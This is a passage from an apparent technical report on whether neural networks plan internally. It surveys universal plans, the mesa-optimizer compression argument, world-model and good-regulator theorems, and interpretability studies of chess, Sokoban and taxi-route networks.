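*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989), a reply to Ginsberg, described a universal plan as a *cache*, a store of results kept to save time later. A robot with such a plan reacts faster on average but needs more memory. Schoppers considered it undesirable either to store everything or to work everything out on the spot, but he defended storing more than Ginsberg would.

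In his original article, Ginsberg had accepted some storage, including approximate universal plans for walking or playing a video game, and he said he wouldn't try to argue that planning for every reasonably likely event was impractical. But he insisted that a system must either plan again when something unlikely happens or remain limited by its designers' earlier decisions. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg 1989) begins by agreeing that some reactive systems specify an action for every situation, while others cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. The second type is close to what this report calls amortized planning. Chapman's system doesn't belong to that type unless the day he spent programming it counts as earlier planning.

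### Which tasks have a compact rule

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) wrote in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that the papers in this debate "do not settle the question" formally. They proved that, for planning problems in general, no universal plan can be small, fast and certain to reach every reachable goal. "Small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow only polynomially with the problem. The proof assumes that the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, doesn't collapse into one of its lower levels. Most specialists believe it doesn't.

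Their proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false". In the planning version, the robot can take an action that makes x true or one that makes it false, but not both. Further actions tick off a clause once one of its parts holds. The goal is to tick off every clause, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A small, fast universal plan for this goal would quickly solve every puzzle with the same number of variables, and the hierarchy would collapse.

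Jonsson and colleagues also showed that the task is trivial if the system can be large or slow. A huge decision tree can store the right next action for every situation and find it quickly. A small program can work out a shortest plan, take its first action and start again. It has to be a shortest plan because a program that starts afresh each time might otherwise do and undo the same action forever. Unlike the tree, this program plans, but it may take an extremely long time. The theorem covers any mechanism, so it rules out small, fast planners as well as small, fast rules. If a small system solves a set of problems quickly, those problems must be easier than the worst cases, and an undiscovered rule might solve them too.

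| Task | Is there a small, fast rule? |
|---|---|
| Find any working plan in Blocksworld | Yes |
| Find any working plan when table space is limited | Yes, but not the usual rule |
| Find the shortest plan in Blocksworld | None known |
| Choose the best move in chess | None known |
| Solve any planning problem | No, if the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse |

Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard (see the first section). Ginsberg gave an informal reason to doubt that chess has a compact rule. Shifting one piece by a square can change the best move, so similar positions can't safely share an answer.

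Blocksworld is unusually easy for a planning problem. Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. But a slightly modified Blocksworld belongs to a class that a program can solve in polynomial time.

Chapman accepted that many tasks require people to make and use plans. He also listed fair criticisms of Pengi, a larger system of the same type that he had built with Philip Agre: it was specific to one domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't detect some kinds of novelty. His block-stacker and the fixed rule both get stuck when the table is full. Ginsberg suggested that if the baby kept moving the first block while a person fetched the second, the person might carry both blocks at once or lock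 the baby in the bathroom.

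## What success at many goals proves about a system's insides

Chapman's block-stacker handles an enormous number of situations with a few rules, but they all belong to one task. People ask language models to plan journeys, repair programs and rearrange blocks, and nobody knows a short rule that covers all of these. This variety is the basis of the strongest general argument that a network has to plan:

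1. The network faces open-ended inputs, far more than anyone could list.
2. It is small compared with the number of inputs, so it can't store an answer to each.
3. Training rewards success on all kinds of inputs, not just a chosen few.
4. A network that succeeds must therefore hold a compact procedure for producing answers.
5. When goals vary widely, the most compact procedure is a model of the world plus a search for actions that reach the goal.
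6. Therefore the network searches, which means it plans.

The storage calculations for ten-block problems support the first four steps. Step 5 is doubtful because it holds only if short rules like Chapman's can't achieve varied goals.

### Search as a way of saving space

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training would produce a network that itself searches, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. One reason they give is compression, since training methods tend to favour less complex networks and a search procedure can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. For example, a list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general path-finding program is fairly short. Training on that single maze might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze.

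Their other main answer is about generalization. Training can spend its effort on tuning the network's responses in advance, or on building a search that the finished network runs in each new situation. Suppose there are *N* situations, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training has a total effort of *P*, and a search that contributes *x* to every situation costs *f*(*x*) to build. The rest of the effort has to be divided among the situations:

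```
effort per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x
```

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search uses 20 of it. With ten situations, the total for each is 100 − *x*, so it's best not to build a search. With 100 situations, the total is 10 + 0.8*x*, so it's best to use all of *P* for search, which gives 50 units per situation instead of 10. Search becomes worthwhile when there are more than 20 situations.

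Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that each situation requires completely different behaviour. One rule is enough for every Blocksworld problem, so *N* is 1 for this purpose. The pressure towards search depends on how many different methods the problems require, which can't be inferred from the number of problems.

The maze example has a similar weakness. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair notes that the rule "stay against the left wall" solves every maze without loops. This rule is probably shorter than any search, and it never compares two routes. It may waste steps in dead ends and can repeat the same path in a maze with loops, so search could still do better on harder mazes. Hubinger and colleagues accept that simple rules are enough for some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe. Their best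 examples of tasks that favour search are chess, Go and shogi, which have a vast number of positions but one general strategy.

Even when search is the shortest procedure, training may not produce it. A program that tries every sequence of moves takes only a few lines but can take a very long time to run. For example, stacking ten blocks from a table into a tower takes nine moves, and there are 90 possible first moves. A forward pass has a fixed amount of computation, so a network needs a procedure that is fast as well as short. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on length to favour search and a penalty on running time to discourage it, because training would then work out useful rules in advance. They offer the "speculative conjecture" that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never contains a search.

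Training also changes a network a little at a time, and part of a search algorithm may be no more useful than having none of it. If every small step towards search makes the network worse, training is unlikely to produce a search algorithm.

Two features of language models are reasons to think they search. First, a reasoning trace lets a model save intermediate results and return to them. Hubinger and colleagues write that this ability makes search easier to learn. Second, people wrote most of the training text, and people sometimes plan. Predicting what people do may require a process similar to human judgement, so a model might learn to search because the writers did, even for problems that a shorter rule would solve.

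### A theorem about agents with many goals

The compression argument depends on what training happens to favour. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, however it was trained and whatever its size or design, must contain a model of its environment if it succeeds at enough multi-step goals. If this is right, it establishes the "model of the world" in step 5 but not the search.

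Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. An action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses an action. A world model, in their sense, is a list of these *transition probabilities*, accurate to within some error. This definition is stricter than the one Othello-GPT meets, because an internal board shows the current position without predicting what a move will do.

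The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent must satisfy a *regret bound*, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent reaches a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must reach it at least 60% of the time.

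The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate each transition probability *p*, with an error no greater than this:

```
error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

### Finding a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose an agent controls a robot arm that moves one block, A, which is always either on the table or on block B. The action "lift" moves A from the table onto B with probability *p* = 0.7, and otherwise A stays on the table. The action "lower" always returns A to the table. An observer who doesn't know *p* can find it by giving the agent a series of goals.

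Each goal involves ten attempts to lift A from the table, and the agent can achieve it in either of two ways:

- start with "lift", then succeed in at most *k* of the ten attempts
- start with "lower", then succeed in more than *k* of them

The opening action only shows which alternative the agent has chosen and doesn't count as an attempt. The agent can't control how many attempts succeed, so it should choose the likelier alternative:

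| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Lower |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Lower |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Lift |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Lift |

A perfect agent switches to "lift" when *k* reaches 7, so the observer estimates *p* as 7/10. If *p* were 0.2, the agent would switch at 2. These goals have a depth of 21, because each of the ten attempts has two sub-goals (lift A from the table, then get the required result) and the opening action adds one. At that depth and with *p* = 0.7, the theorem guarantees that the estimate from a perfect agent is off by at most about 0.145.

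An imperfect agent can choose the less likely alternative when the two probabilities are close. With δ = 0.5, it can do this whenever the less likely alternative is at least half as likely as the other. That is true at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

Deeper goals make up for a higher failure rate. The guarantee is the same for an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 201 as for a perfect agent on goals of depth 21. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If *p* is 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 21 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.01, which is ten times *p*. An agent can therefore do well without knowing much about unlikely outcomes.

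### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent with only one-step goals place no limits on the transition probabilities. Suppose the agent has to get A onto B in the next step. It should choose "lift" whether that works 70% of the time or 7%, so its choice doesn't show which is true. The proof considers environments in which every action has the same effect, so all choices are equally good. Even a perfect agent's choices are therefore compatible with every value of *p*.

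Neither theorem covers ordinary planning problems. Depth counts sub-goals, not moves, so "eventually reach this arrangement of blocks" has a depth of 1 even if it takes hundreds of moves. The error formula requires a depth greater than 1, and the theorem about one-step goals covers only goals that the agent must reach immediately. Solving Blocksworld problems, each with a single final arrangement, therefore doesn't meet the conditions under which Richens and colleagues prove that a system has a world model.

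### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the regret bound, but the method still worked because the agents performed well on average.

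However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a built-in model acquires one, and that question is more interesting for language models.

### Containing a model without using it

In the theorem, an agent "contains" a model if we can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. A lookup table can meet this condition. Someone could write down the robot arm's best opening action for each *k* from 0 to 10, along with what to do afterwards. We could still recover *p* from the point where the entries change from "lower" to "lift", but a machine that reads out these entries doesn't predict anything.

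A lookup table covering every possible goal would be far too large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. That rules out a lookup table for an agent that satisfies the bound on all deep goals, but not a fixed rule. On the test goals above, this rule performs as well as any agent could: open with "lift" if *k* is at least 7 and with "lower" otherwise, then lift A whenever it is on the table and lower it whenever it is on B. The number 7 carries information about the world, but following the rule never requires computing where an action would lead.

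Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, similarly observes that an optimal agent in the proof can move almost at random after its opening action, because it has no time limit and will eventually reach the right state. The only reasoning required is deciding which alternative is more likely.

An agent needs much more than this rule to do well at every deep goal, not just those in the proof. Combining a model with search would be an obvious way to do this, since a good model can help find actions for any well-defined goal, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the only way. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even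 a policy can count as implicitly containing one. On that reading, step 5 could be wrong about the search even if it is right about the model.

### Extensions and limits from 2026

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, because at one half an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and reveal nothing. He also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, the observer could ask the robot arm either to succeed three times in a row or to fail once. Three successes have a 34% chance and one failure has a 30% chance, so a perfect agent chooses the successes. If the goal requires four successes, their chance drops to 24% and the agent chooses the failure. From these two choices, the observer can infer that *p* is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

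His extension to agents that can't fully see their surroundings has the strange consequence that even an agent that sees the same thing in every state must "know" the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the real states. Such an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent sees, it wouldn't need to know the probabilities. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how the tester states the goals.

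In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent satisfies the regret bound. They prove that for an imperfect agent without memory, no δ below 1 works for goals of every depth. Small errors multiply, so an agent that is 99% as good as possible at each sub-goal is about 37% as good after 100 sub-goals and less than 1% after 500. Richens and colleagues had said that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if its goals are deep enough. That remains true, but imperfect agents can't keep satisfying the condition as the goals get deeper.

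Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals designed around a particular transition, its choices reveal that transition's probability, even if it does badly elsewhere. Their error bound is also tighter, at 0.67% against the earlier theorem's 5.31% in one comparison at depth 100. But their test needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to select the transitions where the agent is reliable. They also show that where an agent does badly, the same behaviour would count as good under some false model of the world, so inferring a model from behaviour alone would give the wrong one.

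They also ran an experiment in a maze with 625 positions. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Like the agents in the earlier experiment, this one planned with a learned model because the researchers had programmed it to.

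### Good regulators

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's state. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and a good regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible. They claimed that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

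Richens and colleagues object that the proof establishes only that the best regulator, if it has no unnecessary randomness, always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also meets this condition, and it would be odd to call such a regulator a model.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) extends the result to regulators that see only part of the system. Suppose a greenhouse controller receives weather readings, and a falling barometer and dark clouds each mean an 80% chance of rain. A good regulator without unnecessary complexity must respond to both readings the same way. It then behaves as if it had calculated the chance of rain and used only that number. But a two-line table that lists the same response for each reading behaves identically. Harwood writes that his theorem is about behaviour and shows nothing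 about the regulator's structure except that it is compatible with that behaviour. He says the same of the original theorem and of a version by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents.

One reader of Harwood's post objected that a thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, acknowledge that many artificial systems perform tasks with no apparent model, but they prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having one. Their theorem is about how a system can be described, so it doesn't support the idea that the system plans.

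Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* contains a more ambitious result about structure. It gives a condition under which the best and smallest regulator must build a model internally. The condition involves an *information bottleneck*, a limit on how much information can pass through the regulator. This resembles the compression argument, as Wentworth himself points out.

Two papers from 2026 also try to infer what is inside an agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* gives agents bets on what would happen after certain actions. If an agent does well on average, and the better bet is often clearly better, its memory has to distinguish situations that lead to different predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that aren't told which task they face and have only their past experience to go on. Any knowledge of the world must then be in their memory, since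 it can't be in the instructions. Both results are closer to step 5 than a model recovered from choices is, but they concern the information an agent keeps, and an agent could use a fixed rule to act on that information.

### From behaviour to structure

The missing result would solve the *agent-structure problem*, the question of whether systems that behave like agents must also be built like them. Garrabrant's conjecture, discussed earlier, allowed the agent-like part to be in a system's history, but Altair is interested in the system itself. He defines agent-like structure in much the same way, as a world model, a planning module and a representation of the system's values.

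Altair proposes running every possible system in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform badly. Some lookup tables would perform well enough to remain, so he would also discard any system whose description is too long. He hopes that the remaining systems become more agent-like as the running time and the standard of performance increase. Ideally, a theorem would give the minimum amount of agent-like structure in a network based on its size, running time and performance.

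Nobody has defined how to measure that amount, so Altair says his proposal is not yet even a conjecture. The proposal also depends heavily on the choice of environments, since the fixed rule would survive every stage if they were all Blocksworld problems. Altair wants diverse environments for this kind of reason, but he doesn't specify how diverse they have to be before no rule can survive. He would find it equally exciting if someone proved that a system could perform well everywhere without any agent-like structure.

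## Chess and Sokoban networks that play without a search program

Hubinger and colleagues gave chess as one of their best examples of a task that should lead a network to search, and nobody knows a short rule for finding the best move. But when only a few pieces are left, a lookup table can play perfectly.

### Tables that play perfect endgames

An *endgame tablebase* has an entry for every possible position with a given small set of pieces. The entry records whether the position is a win, a loss or a draw, and usually how far away the win is. A program fills in the entries by working backwards from checkmate. For a white king and queen against a black king, the method is:

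1. List all the positions. There are about 37,000, counting rotated and mirrored boards as the same, and each needs one entry for White to move and another for Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position in which White can move to a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position.
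5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing left to mark. Every other position is a draw.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and it is Black's turn. The king can only go to b8 or d8, and the queen then gives checkmate on b7 or d7. Step 3 has already marked both of those positions, so step 4 marks this one.

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 100:

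| Pieces on the board | Positions | Size of a compact tablebase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

A game starts with 32 pieces, so a table for all of chess is infeasible, and nobody has finished even the eight-piece table. A partial version from 2025 covers only about 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but the chess website Lichess estimates that it covers about half of those that occur in real games. A tester who took positions from real games would therefore greatly overestimate how much the table contains.

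Some forced wins in tablebases take more than 500 moves, which no person or program could work out during a game. The table only returns stored results, though its play would look like extraordinary foresight to an opponent. The program that consults it tries each legal move, looks up the resulting position and picks the best. If the table stored the best moves, the program wouldn't need to compare positions at all. As with tables made by unrolling a planner, the planning happened earlier, when the backward analysis followed every line of play.

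### A network trained on a search program's scores

A network might learn to approximate the results of a search, even in positions it has never seen. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 10 million games from Lichess. Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations, scored every legal move in every position. It spent a twentieth of a second on each move and produced 15.3 billion scores for about 530 million positions. The scoring would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

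The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the score from the position and the move. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per turn, and plays the move with the best predicted score. The program never generates the opponent's replies.

The network isn't a lookup table. Of the positions in the main test, 85.3% were absent from the training data, and most of the others came from the first few moves of a game. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles with known winning sequences, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data. It was also far too small to memorize its training scores. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about one bit for every 16 scores. Copying the answer from a similar position would be unreliable because, as Ginsberg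 noted, shifting one piece by a square can change the best move.

The network's playing strength is less clear. On Lichess, its rating against people in blitz, a fast form of chess, was 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, after the highest title in chess. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs would play on, that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings run well above those from games played in person, and because nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

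Stockfish also chose some of the network's moves. When several moves all seem certain to win, their predicted scores are almost the same, and the network has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may start on one way of winning, switch to another and never finish. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, with no guarantee that it would follow through. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five had a predicted chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish's own evaluation confirmed this.

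Apart from these moves, the system is a clear case of amortized planning. Stockfish compared continuations when it scored the training positions, and the network learned to give similar scores without repeating the search. The paper's original title was *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, which is fair if "search" means a separate program that generates and compares continuations. But the network could still carry out something like a search within a forward pass.

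Ruoss and colleagues mention this possibility. A network processes its input in successive layers, and each could carry out one step of a search. When they compared smaller networks with the same number of parameters, one with two layers solved 55% of the puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81%. This is weak evidence of internal search, since extra layers would also help a network apply more complicated rules of thumb.

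### Information about later moves in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Leela normally combines this network with a search program, which makes it much stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, a Leela network was rated 2292 alone and 2858 with search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search program, so it chose each move in a single forward pass. The network had learned to predict the moves that the search preferred, so it is also a product of amortized planning.

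The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network looks ahead, it stores information about a later move in the numbers for the square where that move ends.

The researchers wanted positions that rules of thumb were unlikely to solve, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker Leela network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

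To test their guess, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on the changed position and copied the numbers it computed for one square at one layer. They then ran it on the original position and pasted those numbers in at the same place. If the network relies on what it stores at that square, this should make it less likely to choose the correct first move.

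Pasting in the numbers for the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also measured the effect of every other square except the changed square and the first move's destination. The most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

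They also found a connection that carries this information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, which determine how much each square draws on the others. Setting this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 connections in the same component together had a much smaller effect.

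Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small separate model that reads one kind of information from a network's internal state. The probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% when trained on a network with random parameters. The network's internal state therefore contains this information, and the interventions show that the network uses it.

### Whether Leela compares lines of play

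The network might look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with others. Jenner and colleagues say that comparing lines might be called search, but they didn't test whether the network does this.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) did test for it, using 609 puzzles in which the network rated two good lines of play about equally. Disrupting the destination square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. So the later moves of both lines affect the decision.

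Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in a newer Leela network. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 internal features that influenced it most. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average. The network seems to assess candidate moves in parallel and mostly independently, then favour the one with the highest score. This way of comparing alternatives is simpler than a search program's, because a search program uses what it finds in one line to decide which line to examine next.

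Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the network's limit. The connection that Jenner and colleagues had found was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed, but it mattered much less in other kinds of puzzle. But it responded to the same pattern of captures whether it came at the start of a line or several moves later, which suggests a general mechanism. Disrupting the square of the opponent's reply had little effect by itself, as Jenner and colleagues had also seen. They suggested that the replies in these puzzles might simply be obvious. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

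### Finding the right move and not playing it

Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the winning move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network from the 2024 study would play if its computation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer, but a different move ranked first at the end.

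They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these puzzles. The third move's destination was still unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. But in these puzzles the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while 87% of the solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's internal state at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

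Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data. The search gave the correct move 93% of its weight on average, so the training method doesn't explain the mistakes. They suggest that the network learned a preference for safety that works in most games and applied it to these puzzles, where it doesn't work.

Lin and colleagues describe a more basic mistake in the newer network. White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29% and preferred another capture. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, which was irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 92%. Switching off the internal feature that detects that pawn had almost the same effect. A program that tried every legal move and checked for checkmate would never make this mistake. The network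 is still very strong when combined with search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's design added more than 100 rating points to Leela, which then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments using search.

These results make it harder to infer what happens inside a network from its moves. A network that makes a wrong move may still have looked ahead, and evidence that it looked ahead doesn't prove that the look-ahead determined its move.

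Puzzles may also be a poor guide to ordinary games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, it improved more at puzzles than any other version they tried, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points. Most of the evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles, so we don't know how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's play in general.

### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

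The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Like planning problems in general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, designed a network with no built-in planner or model of the game and trained it with reinforcement learning. The network has a memory that lasts from one move to the next, and it runs its layers several times before each move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report that its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it could process the starting position ten times before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps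 of training, then grew on hard puzzles and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time for those.

We would expect a planner to benefit from thinking time, but a network could also benefit by using the time to apply simple rules repeatedly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of this design. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

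The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another set of probes predicted the player's own route. Both sets were far more accurate when given the network's internal state than when given only a description of the board. The predicted directions usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the researchers could see a path extend forward from a box or backward from a target. In one puzzle, the network began planning a shorter route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five turns, the plan they read from the network came to match its later moves more closely.

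They then tried to change the plan. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short route. Using the patterns that the probes had learned, they altered the network's internal state to represent "never" on squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size:

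| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | With random changes | Box takes the long route | With random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random changes varied widely between attempts, but the gap at the third layer is large for both kinds of route. The network's behaviour therefore depends on the plan that the probes read. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is less systematic, since it comes mainly from individual examples.

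Taufeeque and colleagues provided some of the missing detail by working out how a network of this design builds its plans. They found that it stores them in sets of numbers laid out like the board, which they call *path channels*. Each channel represents one direction. Suppose a box starts in the top left corner of this part of a puzzle and has to reach the target T:

```
↓  .  .
↓  .  .
→  →  T
```

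A "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the path, and a "right" channel on the next two. The connections between channels extend the path one square at a time in the direction of the push. These connections contain part of a model of the game, since they reflect where a box ends up after each push. When a path reaches a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

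To test whether the network depends on these channels, the researchers erased what 59 of them had carried over from earlier moves, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. After they made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, it solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board.

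This comes close to planning in the strict sense. The network represents possible pushes and where they lead, drops routes that don't work, and chooses between the remaining routes. Nobody programmed it to do this, but its design made the skill easier to learn, because its memory has the same layout as the board and it can repeat its calculations before each move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design, but they consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

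### Why text is harder to study than a board game

Good play didn't reveal which of these systems were planning. A tablebase plays perfectly without planning, while Leela's network often looks ahead but can overlook an immediate checkmate. Researchers learned much more from interventions, especially in Sokoban, but these worked well partly because the games suited them.

Chess has one clear goal, fixed rules and about 30 legal moves in a position. A search program can find the best continuation, so Jenner and colleagues knew which later move to look for in the network. They could also guess where to look, because the network stores information square by square. They caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly and that their findings don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

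A language model can continue a text in a huge number of acceptable ways, and often nobody has stated a goal. If the model is preparing for something it will write several words later, researchers have to work out what that is without a search program they can consult, and then find it in the network without a board they can use as a guide.

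## A network that gives taxi routes without a coherent map

Driving directions are sequences of words, like ordinary text, but a street map determines which words can come next, as the rules of a board game determine which moves are legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same type as language models only on directions, then tested whether the networks had recovered the map of Manhattan.

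### Routes between new pairs of places

The researchers took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and used a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gives a start and a destination, lists the moves as compass directions (N, SE and so on) and ends with an arrival marker. The network never receives the map or the intersections along the way.

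There were three training sets:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between its two ends
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes that would be shortest if some streets took more or less time, as they do in traffic
- **Random walks:** 91 million wandering routes

For new pairs of start and destination, the networks gave valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

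This rules out a table of complete routes, because the test pairs would have no entries. But the test problems were only partly new, since a shortest route from the Battery to Harlem that passes through Times Square also contains the shortest route from Times Square to Harlem. The 2.9 million training routes contain about 110 million moves, and there are only about 21 million combinations of current intersection and destination. Each combination came up about five times on average, though those on busy streets came up more often. A table that gave the next move for each combination would need about 63 million bits, which would fit easily in the network's 89 million parameters. It could produce every route in the test, as long as something kept track of the taxi's location.

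### Testing whether two routes lead to the same place

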